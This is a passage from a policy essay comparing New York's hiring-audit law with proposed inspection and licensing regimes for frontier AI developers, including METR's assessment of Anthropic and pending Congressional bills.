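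A regulator with legal powers could examine the evidence METR saw without giving it to competitors, as the government can with a bank's confidential accounts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the assessment and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting it. Mowshowitz also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would at least give elected representatives the full report.

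Some bills in Congress would make inspection permanent, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

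These powers would fix problems that disclosure can't. A company could not cancel a check it found inconvenient, and evaluators would not need to stay on good terms with the company. A regulator could also examine models before release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to publish a report when it releases a model to others, but by then it may have been using the model internally for months. Brinsa notes that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record covers only earlier generations.

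The speed of AI development is another reason for inspection. If a company's progress doubles in speed, changes that used to take two years would happen between yearly audits like Illinois's. Evaluators who work inside the company all year would not have to wait for the next report.

But the local record suggests that legal powers alone are not enough. DCWP's commissioner could open investigations and issue subpoenas, yet the agency reviewed only employers that had published an audit. A federal regulator would need people who can judge evidence about frontier models, and the companies it supervised would compete to hire them. If it relied on confidential evidence, its decisions could be hard to check, and the public would have to trust the regulator instead of METR. That trust would be more reasonable if the regulator had to publish its conclusions, its uncertainty and a list of what it had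 withheld.

A power to block models also makes mistakes more harmful. METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A regulator that banned a model on such evidence might needlessly keep a useful product off the market, while one that waited for certainty might act too late. A power to demand further tests or delay a release for a fixed time would suit evidence this uncertain better than a choice between approval and a ban.

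### How far the comparison goes

Local Law 144 covers a very large number of employers, most of which nobody was watching. Its most damaging fault is that outsiders can't tell which employers owe an audit. That problem largely disappears when a law covers only a handful of famous companies, so the fact that most employers published nothing is not a good reason to predict that most frontier developers will do the same.

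The hiring law also had an easier task. An auditor can count how many women a tool moved forward, even if the count has flaws. A frontier auditor has no large set of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and so has to judge forecasts, safeguards and indirect tests. Bias audits were poor even though the arithmetic was simple, which is a reason to expect trouble with Illinois's audits unless the state controls who may be an auditor and what they can see.

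Employers and frontier developers also have different motives. An employer gains nothing from announcing that its software rejects more women. A frontier developer may want investors to believe that its models are improving quickly and regulators to believe that the risks are under control, so it could overstate its progress in one document and understate it in another.

METR's assessment is also a single case, and the company involved, Anthropic, volunteered. Anthropic may be more open than its competitors, so a developer that cooperates only because the law requires it may be harder to examine. Once New York's office can question companies, the better test will be whether it does so and how a reluctant company responds.
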